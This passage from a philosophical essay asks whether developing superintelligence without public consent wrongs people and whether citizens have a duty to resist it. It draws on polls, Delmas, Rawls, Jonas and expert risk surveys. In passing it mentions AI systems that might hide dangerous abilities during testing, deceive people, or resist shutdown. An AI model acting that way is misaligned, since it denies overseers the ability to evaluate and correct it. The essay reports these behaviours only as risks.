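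A regulator might judge a shared danger better than voters would, because experts can examine evidence that ordinary people don't have time to read. People already rely on regulators to judge drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A funder that approves dangerous research on pathogens can defend its decision on the same grounds.

Drug approval is a limited model for consent to superintelligence. Each patient can still refuse an approved drug, but nobody could decline a superintelligence, so a regulator's approval would have to replace individual consent. A regulator has only the authority that some law gives it. An agency with powers over privacy or product safety can't authorise a risk of extinction just because no other agency has the job.

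### Technology as an experiment on the public

Nobody can tell the public the risks of a really new technology, because nobody knows them. Some writers on engineering ethics have concluded that engineering is a kind of experiment on society. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has built on this idea by listing the conditions that a responsible experiment should meet. The people running it should start small, contain the hazards, watch what happens, and be able and willing to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. The people at risk should have some influence over how it runs and be able to withdraw. Any harm should be reversible, and if it isn't, the victims should receive compensation.

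This is more realistic than asking people to sign a form that nobody could fill in honestly. It also gives them a continuing say, which answers Hansson's complaint about finished proposals. A town testing a few self-driving buses on one route can meet most of the conditions.

Extinction cannot meet the last few conditions, because nobody can withdraw from it, reverse it, or compensate the victims. A developer might answer that it would reach superintelligence by small steps, each of which it could contain and reverse, so that no single step would risk everyone's life. This is the best case for the approach, and it gives a reason to prefer gradual development to a sudden jump. But it assumes that the developer will recognise the last safe step. If a system's dangerous abilities appear only after its release, or if the system can hide them during testing, as Häggström fears, the experiment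 may become irreversible before anyone notices.

### Unchecked power

A company could build a dangerous AI, look after it carefully, and never hurt anyone. Philosophers in the republican tradition of political thought think the company may still wrong people, because their safety depends on its goodwill. They call this domination, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. Their familiar example is a slave who lives comfortably, but only for as long as his master stays kind.

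Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the idea to AI, using Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of "dominating risk impositions". On this account, imposing a risk dominates the people exposed to it when they depend on whoever imposes it, have less power, and cannot limit or control that party's ability to endanger them. In the paper's robotaxi example, a passenger depends on the company that runs the taxi, but it doesn't dominate her because she has chosen to ride and the company is accountable to her. A cyclist on the same street has made no such choice. She can campaign for a ban, but within the limits of traffic law the company decides how much danger she will face.

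Power of this kind stops being arbitrary when it is limited by effective rules that everyone knows about, or when the people at risk have authorized somebody to decide for them and can hold that person to account. This avoids the veto dilemma, because the cyclist needs some assurance that the company answers to somebody else but doesn't need the right to stop every robotaxi. A safety policy that a company writes itself and can change at will would not be enough.

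On this view, elected leaders can dominate people too. Cremer and Kemp recall Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". Americans had elected Nixon, but nobody could overrule him in those 25 minutes.

The republican view explains better than the alternatives why people resent having someone gamble with their lives even when the odds are good. But it can't be the whole answer. Douglas and colleagues rely partly on holding decision-makers accountable after the event, through blame and the duty to compensate. Neither would be possible after human extinction, so only controls that work in advance would count. Those controls might be clear and effective but still far too lax. If a law let every licensed company impose a 5% risk of extinction, the companies' power would no longer be arbitrary, but people would still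 have good reason to object.

They also warn of moral hazard, where the people who decide about a risk get the benefit while others face the danger. This point fits extinction less well, because AI executives would die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful that the owners of a polluting factory may lack. But executives also stand to gain far more than most people if things go well, so they may still accept worse odds than the public would.

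### People without a vote

If Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, voted to allow superintelligence after a fair campaign, they would authorise the risk only for themselves. A treaty negotiated by governments on their citizens' behalf would come closer to authorising it for everyone than any national law. But some governments aren't accountable to their own people, and requiring unanimity among nearly 200 states would let any one of them veto the treaty.

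The debate about geoengineering faces the same difficulty. Critics of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight insist that nobody should do it without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, reply that consent is not absolute and that others can override it. If one country refuses a scheme that would save another from lethal heat, it may be protecting its own people, but it is also deciding what happens to the other's, and it is hard to see why its refusal should always win. A country that refused to allow AI could be in the same position if AI would cure many diseases elsewhere.

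Children are in the opposite position from foreigners, because they have representatives but no vote. In medicine, a proxy decides for a patient who cannot, and a child's proxy is usually a parent, who must decide for the child's sake. A father who hopes that AI will cure his own cancer has a conflict of interest when he accepts its risks on his daughter's behalf, and a parliament of middle-aged people may have the same conflict.

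Future people can't consent to anything we do now. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that the principle of informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that later generations would inherit. Future people's lack of consent also seems to give no reason to restrict technologies that endanger humanity. If humanity dies out, those people will never exist to complain, and if it survives, they will inherit many things they did not agree to, most of them harmless. Their interests can still count, but consent is the wrong way to protect them.

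Cremer and Kemp conclude, more hopefully, that decisions about extinction should be as democratic as possible, even if they can never be perfectly so. They give three reasons. The future of humanity is a communal project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Democracies should also make better decisions, since a varied group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a uniform group of individually better ones. And ordinary voters are a safeguard, because they are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill a large part of the electorate.

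The second reason is the weakest because it rests largely on mathematical models and computer simulations of people solving a problem together. Millions of voters who spend little time on a subject may not behave like the people in a model. The third has some historical support. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended widespread changes in policy. In such an assembly, ordinary people hear evidence and debate it before deciding, so their approval comes closer to informed consent than a vote cast after seeing a few advertisements.

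Cremer and Kemp direct their argument partly at people who want to prevent extinction. They worry about proposals such as Bostrom's for worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building a catastrophic weapon, and think ordinary citizens should approve such measures first. If Cremer and Kemp are right, opponents of AI also need public approval for the measures they want governments to impose.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

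Nobody has held a vote on superintelligence, so polls are the nearest available evidence. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked Americans about the pace of AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The research firm Public First asked about a pause in a poll for Politico (The Blaze, 2026, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*). The progressive firm Data for Progress asked about a particular bill, as Common Dreams reports. Bryson Gillette ran a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Two further polls measured how much voters care. One was by the magazine The Argument (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), and the other was for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after the AI industry opposed his run for Congress (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI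 development*).

| Poll | Reported by | Dates | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Bryson Gillette | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64% would allow superhuman AI never, or only after proof that it is safe and controllable; 16% would go ahead |
| The Argument | Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think AI is likely to cause extinction; 6% rank AI among their top two issues |
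| Politico | The Blaze | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | 48% want a pause, 31% want to continue, 22% don't know |
| Data for Progress | Common Dreams | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | 68% support the bill, 25% oppose it |
| Bores's organisation | Gold | September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Half think AI is moving too fast; AI ranks last of 13 issues |
| AP-NORC | Labow | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% think AI is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace |

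Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. In a Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republican voters and 72% of Democratic voters supported the bill.

That need not conflict with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll which found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, because the bill would permanently stop only one kind of AI. Someone can consistently want better medical software, slower progress in general and no superintelligence at all. Likewise, only 30% of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% objected to it but would allow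 it once developers had confirmed that it was safe.

Some of the differences between the polls probably come from the questions. Data for Progress found 20 points more support for its bill than Public First found for a pause, but the bill combines a pause with new rules and a ban on the most frightening systems. Public First asked about a pause on its own, and more than a fifth of people said they did not know. A sponsor can also choose alternatives that favour its position. In the poll for Bores's organisation, voters predictably thought that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide about advanced AI, scientific organisations and government regulators ranked highest and technology companies came fourth.

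Bryson Gillette also asked people whether the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Two thirds said it was, but 23% called it a bad reason. It is hard to believe that so many Americans are unconcerned about extinction. Some may have been confused by a question about "good reasons not to", so a difference of a few points between polls shouldn't carry much weight.

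In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought AI could end humanity but did not rank it as a top issue. Jain says voters treat a danger as theoretical until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans. Another possible explanation is that people see no point in voting on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job of handling AI.

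None of this amounts to consent, even from the minority who want development to continue. The respondents did not decide anything, and most knew they were giving a quick opinion to a stranger. Many also lacked the relevant facts. Fewer than half of Bryson Gillette's respondents could correctly say whether AI can already deceive people.

The majorities who want AI to slow down have not refused on everyone's behalf either. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a patient's refusal of treatment often counts even when she knows too little to give valid consent. By that standard, the 30% of survey respondents who would never allow superhuman AI have refused for themselves. That proves individual consent is missing, but those 600 people can't veto a technology for the rest of the world, and neither could a majority of the 2,000 surveyed.

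The polls are more useful as evidence against other claims. A company can't plausibly say that everyone would agree to superintelligence if asked, when 64% of people reject it on present terms. Governments would also struggle to argue that voters have already authorised it. The Blaze reports that President Trump rejected a ban on superintelligence because he thinks America should lead the AI race. He won an election, but 31% of adults approve of how he is dealing with AI, and voters who rank it last of 13 issues probably don't choose candidates because of it. So for AI in late 2026, premise 3 looks sound with respect to consent and public decisions.

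### The people who would die waiting

A serious argument against a pause is that it could also endanger people without their consent. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that AI might help to cure. If a pause delays the cures, some people will die because of it. In Bryson Gillette's survey of Americans, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, but only 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

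Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because without it they will all die anyway. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and a successful superintelligence would give her 1,000. If she cares only about her expected years of life, she should accept any risk of death below 96%, since a 4% chance of 1,000 years gives her an expected 40 years.

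That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most people who want a pause propose building it later, if at all, so it is fairer to compare building it now with building it a year from now. Suppose AI would save everyone who would otherwise die in that year. Those 60 million people are 0.75% of humanity so, counting lives equally, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI brought only ordinary cures that gave those people an average of ten more years, they would gain 600 million years of life in total. Extinction would deprive eight billion people of about 320 billion years, assuming they have 40 left on average, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.19 percentage points.

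Whether a year's delay would reduce the risk that much depends on how large the risk is and how people would use the year. If the risk is 10% or more, as Häggström believes, a year of serious safety research might easily be enough. If the risk is one in a million, no delay could be enough, because there isn't that much risk to remove. The argument from delay is therefore strong against people who want to stop AI over a tiny risk, but much weaker against people who think the risk is large and would fall with time.

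Bostrom's comparison with surgery is also an odd argument against consent, because the patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on her against her will would wrong her even if the odds favoured the operation, and he would certainly wrong her if he also operated on everyone else in the hospital.

Still, nobody consented to delay. A dying man would veto a pause if he could, just as the frightened family would veto superintelligence. If everyone must agree, both options are forbidden, even though one of them has to happen. But in medicine the two vetoes differ, since a patient may refuse an operation but can't demand one regardless of the effect on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an organ waiting list, which can be fair even to a patient who insists on having the next kidney. Similarly, the dying man can ask for help, but he doesn't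 seem entitled to help that endangers eight billion other people.

A defender of AI could object that a pause does more than withhold help. A government would be threatening to punish companies that were trying to provide it, and someone who holds back a rescuer is more than a bystander. This is a good objection, so supporters of a pause can't excuse themselves by saying that disease does the killing. But holding back a rescuer can be right. People on a crowded beach may stop him from driving through at speed if the danger to them is real and he has no safer way to reach the drowning man.

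Unlike extinction, a pause is also reversible, because a legislature can end it when it learns more. But the deaths that occur during a pause are permanent, so this difference matters less the longer the pause lasts. Reversibility gives little support to a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, unless a later legislature would be willing to repeal it.

Rapid AI development and a pause are similar enough that both need a public decision, though they are not quite symmetrical. If a fair procedure heard from people on both sides, including people abroad, and then approved one of these options, those who wanted the other would lose much of their complaint. A company that goes ahead on its own has no such approval, even if it hopes to save many lives.

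## Why a wrong done to everyone might create a duty to resist

Suppose a company is developing superintelligence without anyone's permission, and so wrongs everyone it endangers. That alone does not oblige anyone to resist, because people are usually free to overlook the wrongs they suffer. A customer cheated of $20 by a shopkeeper may demand the money back, but she may also decide that it isn't worth an afternoon. Under premise 4, however, people must resist a grave wrong that institutions fail to stop, so there must be some reason why they aren't free to overlook it.

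The reviewer of Delmas in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who doubts that the oppressed must resist, suggests that the duty may fall on privileged people instead. A risk of extinction makes everyone a victim, so if victims have only a right to resist, perhaps nobody has a duty. But a victim can waive only her own complaint. A customer cheated of $20 may let it go, but she can't forgive the shopkeeper for cheating the next person. Likewise, someone who accepts her own risk of dying can't accept it for her neighbours or their children. If she has a duty to resist, she probably owes it to them.

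Delmas argues for such a duty from the four main grounds given for obeying the law: justice, fair play, rescue and membership of a political community. Delmas thinks anyone who accepts one of these grounds is also committed to a duty to resist injustice. Montgomery (2022), in *A Contestatory Theory of Political Obligations*, agrees that the same principle can require people to obey in some circumstances and disobey in others. He thinks philosophers give up on a principle too soon when it fails to support a general duty to obey the law, since it may still support narrower duties. A narrow duty would be enough for premise 4.

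### Rawls's duty to create just institutions

The American philosopher John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that everyone has a natural duty of justice, whether or not they have promised anything. Lim explains in *Clarifying Our Duties to Resist* that this duty has two parts. People must support and comply with the just institutions that apply to them, and they must help create just institutions where none exist, at least if the burden on them isn't too great. Delmas relies on the second part to argue that the duty of justice can require people to resist if institutions are unjust or missing and resistance would improve them.

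Suzanne Smith (2019), in *Book Review*, lists the failures that Delmas thinks trigger a duty to resist. They include denying citizens equal status, wronging foreigners, official misconduct, public ignorance, and "deliberative inertia", where an important issue cannot get onto the public agenda. Some of these fit dangerous technologies well. The leaders of the Manhattan Project decided in secret whether to risk igniting the atmosphere, and nuclear-armed states endanger foreigners who have no say. Deliberative inertia is harder to find with AI in 2026, when pollsters regularly ask about it and a bill in Congress would ban some of it. The more obvious failure is that no institution can refuse permission on behalf of everyone at risk.

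Montgomery describes a common complaint that Rawls's duty doesn't tie people to their own state. If Swedish institutions are just, a Norwegian seems to have as much reason to support them as to support Norway's. This makes it hard to explain why Norwegians should obey Norwegian law in particular, but it also lets the duty apply to dangers that cross borders. For example, a farmer in Kenya could have a duty to support a treaty that restrains an American company.

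However, this duty only requires people to help set up a fair institution, whose decisions they can't know in advance. If it approved superintelligence, someone who accepted only this ground for a duty to resist could still argue against the decision, but would no longer have that duty.

### Fair play and membership

According to the principle of fair play, people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must carry their share of the burden. Someone who draws water from a well her neighbours maintain should help maintain it. Delmas applies the principle to schemes that harm or exploit people. Those who take part must stop benefiting from the scheme. But leaving often demands too much of them, and compensating the victims is often too complicated, so they have to try to reform the scheme.

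Climate change fits this argument well. A European who heats her house with gas and flies on holiday benefits from an energy system that endangers people who emit far less. She can't easily leave that system or work out whom to repay. Nuclear deterrence partly fits, because a state's nuclear weapons may protect its citizens while endangering foreigners. But most people take no part in any common scheme to build superintelligence. A shareholder may have profits to give up, but a farmer with no connection to the AI industry has none.

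Delmas also thinks that even victims are free-riding if they leave resistance to others. *Do Victims of Injustice Have a Fairness-Based Duty to Resist?* (2022) argues instead that victims, unlike people who benefit from an injustice, don't free-ride when they stay out of the struggle. If so, people who are endangered by a risk of extinction but don't benefit from it have no duty of fair play to resist. That seems too lenient. If a woman spends her weekends campaigning while her brother, who shares her fears, stays home, her success would make him safer through work he left to her.

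Robert Nozick would have defended the brother. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that a resident who had enjoyed the broadcasts must therefore take a turn, because giving people things they never asked for does not oblige them to give something back. Being saved from extinction is also a benefit that people cannot decline. Nozick's reply is stronger for a dying man who wants AI as soon as possible than for the brother, because the brother hopes his sister will win.

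The membership ground starts from the equal respect that fellow citizens owe one another. According to Suzanne Smith, Delmas combines this with a duty to defend human dignity and concludes that people must resist violations of their own dignity as well as other people's. That would directly close the gap in premise 4, because a victim who ignored the wrong would be failing in her own duty. But the usual examples are practices such as segregation, which treat some citizens as inferior, whereas a risk of extinction doesn't single anyone out.

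A company that risks strangers' lives may still insult them by treating their views as irrelevant. If so, it insults them as human beings rather than as fellow citizens, which most of them are not. Chris Bertram, who reviewed the book for Crooked Timber, found membership the hardest of the four grounds to understand and suggested that common humanity might be a fifth. That ground would cover the Kenyan farmer, but it is close to the duty of justice, which already covers her.

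### Rescue without a culprit

The philosopher Christopher Wellman used the Samaritan duty to defend obedience to law. He argued that without a state everyone would live in dangerous chaos, so each citizen helps rescue the others by obeying the law. Delmas replies that the law sometimes creates danger or forbids rescue. Bertram gives examples of forbidden rescue from the Arizona desert and the Mediterranean, where governments have forbidden people to help migrants.

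A duty to rescue does not depend on anyone having done wrong, so it applies even to people who neither profit from a technology nor live in the country that develops it. It is probably the best of the four grounds for someone who doubts that imposing a risk is wrong in itself.

But writing to a legislator about AI is not much like pulling a drowning child out of a pond, where the rescuer can see the danger, knows that his help will work, and will be finished in a few minutes. The legal philosopher Leslie Green writes in *A Lenten thought on good Samaritans* (2020) that the law's duty to rescue, where there is one, covers easy rescue, and that he never understood why Wellman called a duty of beneficence "Samaritan". Campaigning against a technology looks more like giving to famine relief, where most people think they have more choice about when and how much to help. Klosko writes in *Samaritanism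 and Political Obligation* that the ordinary duty to rescue holds only if helping is not unduly burdensome. Campaigning for an hour a week can take thousands of hours over a lifetime.

It is also unclear whom a Samaritan should rescue. A man dying of cancer is in graver and more certain danger than a healthy person whom AI might kill, and someone who wants to rescue him may think she should help the AI companies in the hope of a cure. A rescuer has to believe that slowing the technology would protect more people than it would harm before her duty to rescue becomes a duty to resist.

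### Objections to Delmas

Michael Sevel, who reviewed Delmas for Rutgers in 2022, complains that she never makes clear how a duty to obey the law supports a duty to resist. If she means that the usual theories of obedience imply the duties she defends, he thinks that would be remarkable, because Rawls's argument for obeying the law could then also require people to riot or even commit terrorism. If she means only that the theories are compatible with those duties, then people could accept all four theories and still have no duty to resist.

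The answer differs for each ground. Rawls's duty does imply something about resistance, because half of that duty is to help create just institutions. The Samaritan duty does too, because obeying the law is only one way to protect people. Neither implies that violence is acceptable, since separate moral limits apply to how people may pursue a good aim. Fair play is more vulnerable to Sevel's objection, because a duty to contribute to fair schemes doesn't obviously include a duty to fight unfair ones. A person might satisfy the duty of fair play just by staying out of unfair schemes.

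Delmas's argument may also prove too much. She thinks people should oppose police killings, mass incarceration, sexual violence, and unjust trade and energy policies, among other things, and she admits that this is "a tall moral order". Nobody can work on all of it, so she lets people choose which causes to take up. But then someone could spend her life on prison reform, ignore the risk of extinction, and still fulfil her duty completely. Delmas could reply that extinction would end prison reform along with everything else. If the risk is large, that gives the reformer a good reason to do something about it, though perhaps no more than sign a petition or vote with the risk in mind.

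Another objection is that resistance is admirable but not a duty, because it demands too much. Manal al-Sharif, for example, went to jail after she filmed herself driving in Saudi Arabia when the country still banned women from driving. Delmas replies that the duty she defends doesn't require heroic sacrifice, and that we admire resisters because resisting is difficult and many of us fail to do what we should. People can admire someone for doing her duty, as when a witness testifies against a gangster.

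That deals with how much resistance demands of people, but it doesn't show that they owe even its easiest forms. Delmas forbids doing nothing "insofar as doing nothing amounts to supporting the unjust status quo". A white passenger who quietly took her seat on a segregated bus helped to keep segregation going. But a farmer who has nothing to do with AI doesn't help anyone build it by staying at home, so if she has a duty to resist, it must come from justice or rescue.

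A further difficulty is that the law permits most of what resisters oppose. People may lawfully burn petrol, and nuclear-armed states generally keep their weapons lawfully under their own constitutions. Delmas works from kinds of injustice that many people already recognise, but Lim points out that sometimes neither the law nor the public recognises an injustice. In 1872 Susan B. Anthony and fourteen other women were arrested for voting in Rochester, New York. Anthony argued that women were citizens and that the constitution protected the privileges of citizens. In 1875 the Supreme Court unanimously held, in another woman's case, that women were citizens but that citizenship didn't include the right to vote. Most of the public also saw no injustice, so Anthony had to persuade Americans to accept a broader idea of equality, not just to live up to their existing principles.

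Lim concludes that any duty Anthony had must have rested on the new principle, not that she was wrong. AI companies could say that they, too, are following the accepted rules, since most firms may sell a new product first and pay for any damage later. But the same societies require approval before a company sells a new drug or opens a nuclear reactor. A citizen who wants superintelligence to require similar approval is asking her society to extend a principle it already accepts, so her case is easier than Anthony's. Opponents of nuclear deterrence may have to change more minds, because many people think a government may threaten terrible retaliation to protect its citizens. A campaigner's new principle can also be mistaken. Lim notes that prominent suffragists thought poor and immigrant people did not deserve the vote.

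### Jonas's imperative

A risk of extinction that everyone freely accepted would be hard to call unfair or disrespectful, but the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought taking it would still be wrong. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had given people powers that earlier moralists never had to consider. He proposed that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". In his view, Achilles was entitled to choose a short and glorious life over a long and dull one because the life was his own, but no generation may make that choice for humanity.

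Jonas realised that he couldn't derive this rule from Kant, who asked whether a person could consistently want everyone to act as she does. Someone can consistently want a splendid present with no future after it. Jonas therefore needed another reason why humanity should continue to exist, and he admitted that it might be impossible to give one without religion.

Riedener (2021) offers a religious reason in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that God gave people a natural inclination to preserve the species. The resulting duty belongs to humanity as a whole rather than to each person, so some people may remain celibate. Riedener argues that if humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in this duty completely and irreversibly, and would also commit the sin of pride by overestimating its control over its own inventions.

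An atheist who sees nothing wrong with humanity dying out peacefully won't accept this argument. Jonas's word "genuine" also raises the same problem as Bostrom's "desirable future development", because people disagree about which kinds of life count. Neither argument implies much about what ordinary people must do. Jonas addressed his rule mainly to public policy, and Riedener asks what humanity ought to do, leaving aside what any individual should do. Still, someone who accepted Jonas's rule and doubted everything in Delmas would have to oppose a policy that risked humanity's survival, even if the public had voted for it.

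### Children and future people

The duty to protect children is a less metaphysical reason to resist. More than two billion people alive today are under 18, and few of them can organise a campaign. Parents must protect their children from serious danger when they reasonably can, and most people think other adults should help when parents can't manage alone. A parent can't protect only her own child from extinction, so she has to join an effort to protect all children. But the best way to protect a child depends on the dangers that child faces, and the mother of a girl with leukaemia may reasonably think her duty is to support faster AI because it might help find a cure.

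Duties to people who don't yet exist are more puzzling. Delmas quotes the English suffragist Emmeline Pankhurst, who told women that they owed militancy to themselves, to less fortunate women, and "to all those who are to come after her". Pankhurst could assume that there would be such people, but after an extinction there would be none, so it is hard to say whom people would have failed by not resisting. After a collapse without recovery, generations of survivors might live in misery. So someone who relies only on duties to future people has a clearer reason to resist nuclear weapons, which might leave survivors, than a technology that would kill everyone at once.

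### What kind of duty survives

Each ground would ask something different of a person who rejected all the others.

| Ground | What she must do | To whom she owes it | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural duty of justice | Help to create or repair a fair institution that controls the risk | Everyone whom the institution should protect | No such institution exists, or it ignores some of the people at risk |
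| Fair play | Stop benefiting from the risk, or work for reform | The people whom the scheme harms | She benefits from an unfair scheme |
| Samaritan duty | Help to reduce the danger at reasonable cost | Everyone in danger | Nobody else is dealing with the danger adequately |
| Membership | Oppose treatment that denies people equal respect | Her fellow citizens and herself | Her state inflicts or tolerates such treatment |
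| Jonas's imperative | Refuse to endanger humanity's survival, and support policies that protect it | No particular person | Someone puts that survival at stake, even with public approval |
| Care for children | Help to protect them from the danger | Children alive now | Their parents can't protect them alone |

Justice and rescue make the best combination. Rescue explains why people should care about a danger they neither created nor profit from, while justice explains why they should seek a fair public decision rather than help whichever side they expect to save more lives. Together they support an imperfect duty to help bring such dangers under the control of institutions that answer to the people at risk. Each person owes this duty to the others in danger, especially children, so she can't escape it by accepting the risk for herself. She can usually choose when and how to act, but not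 always. In Bertram's example, someone who sees racial abuse on public transport must act immediately if she can do so without serious danger. A legislator with the deciding vote on a treaty would be in a similar position.

The duty begins when no institution has both the authority and the power to refuse the risk, or when one exists but ignores many of the people in danger. Disliking a fair institution's decision is not enough to create the duty. In the case of AI, an American could fulfil the duty by campaigning for the Sanders-Casar bill, or for a treaty instead, because the bill's federal regulator would not answer to the foreigners whom American companies endanger.

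## Acting on a danger that experts dispute

Premise 1 is that some people impose a serious risk of extinction on everyone. A citizen considering a campaign for a treaty on superintelligence can't check this herself. She has never trained an AI model, and experts give very different estimates of the danger. She has to decide whether what they tell her is enough to oblige her to act.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

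What a person ought to do may depend on the facts, on the evidence, or on her own beliefs. Suppose a patient has an infection that penicillin would cure, but his chart wrongly lists a dangerous allergy to penicillin and a weaker antibiotic to use instead. His doctor skims the chart, misses both entries, and concludes that he has a virus and needs only rest. She ought to prescribe penicillin if her duty depends on the facts, prescribe the weaker antibiotic if it depends on the evidence, and send him home to rest if it depends on her beliefs.

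If a duty to resist a technology depended on whether it was actually dangerous, nobody could tell whether they had the duty until the technology had either killed everyone or proved harmless. Nobody could have had a duty to oppose the Trinity test for fear that it would ignite the atmosphere, since that danger turned out not to be real. If the duty depended on a person's beliefs instead, people could too easily avoid it by never reading about the subject, and it would bind a man who had convinced himself that phone masts were about to end the world.

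The duty to resist should depend on what a reasonable person would conclude from the information she could get with moderate effort. But a person's actual beliefs still affect how much she can be blamed. Someone who fears superintelligence and does nothing to resist it is easier to criticise than someone who has never heard of it.

A person can be justified in resisting a technology without believing that it is likely to cause extinction. A family leaves the house when the smoke alarm goes off, although most alarms are false, because going outside is a minor inconvenience and staying could kill them. How much evidence a person needs depends on what would be lost if they were wrong. Signing a petition takes a minute, so modest evidence is enough. Giving up a career requires more evidence, and damaging a data centre requires more still, because a mistake would harm other people.

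### Who has to prove what

Häggström's demand that developers first show the risk to be small puts the burden of proof on the party that imposes the risk. The developer chose to build the system, expects to profit from it, and can examine it more closely than any outsider. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts judged developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them.

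A developer could reply that nobody can prove the absence of danger. Häggström himself doubts that testing could prove it, because no finite set of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used, and people tend to discover new abilities in the leading models for months after release. If he is right, demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban, at least for now. But regulators ask an aircraft manufacturer only for enough evidence to satisfy an independent reviewer that a crash is very unlikely, not for proof that the plane can never crash. It isn't obviously unfair to ask the same of an AI company, even if the company can't yet provide such evidence.

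Objectors also have a burden of proof, which depends on what they ask for. A campaigner who asks a company to explain its safety tests needs only a reasonable worry. If she asks a legislature for a ban, she should have grounds for thinking it would do more good than harm, because officials would punish people who break it and it might delay cures.

Policymakers often appeal to a similar idea, the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

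The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because doing nothing and regulating both carry risks. The principle forbids building superintelligence, which might kill everyone, but it also seems to forbid a ban, which might leave humanity without its best defence against an engineered plague. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered this sort of objection by limiting the principle to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, some options could have unacceptable results, and people care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The last condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI, because people who are dying care a great deal about a cure it might help find.

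The Rio version avoids Sunstein's objection because it requires only cost-effective measures. For the same reason, it can't settle whether to ban superintelligence. But it rules out a common reason for inaction, that the experts have not yet agreed.

### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round of a survey that began in 2016. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and it released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

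For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Saeri and colleagues asked about smaller disasters and let their experts read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that asked only about extinction.

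| Source | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | About 1,500 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A panel of AI experts, May to June 2026 | A catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills over 10% of people | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
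| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | A disaster by late 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |
| Earlier tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues | Forecasters | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |

These figures are less comparable than they look because they cover different outcomes. Someone who expects AI to cause a $100 billion loss may think extinction absurd. The AI Impacts question covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines, which might not count as extinction or collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute's question covers disasters that would leave most of humanity alive, so the same experts would presumably give a lower figure for extinction. Some laboratory staff are more worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill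 us all?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

Saeri and colleagues describe the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, as a catalogue of threats ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. A reader can learn from such a catalogue which dangers experts take seriously, but she would still need to know how likely each one is.

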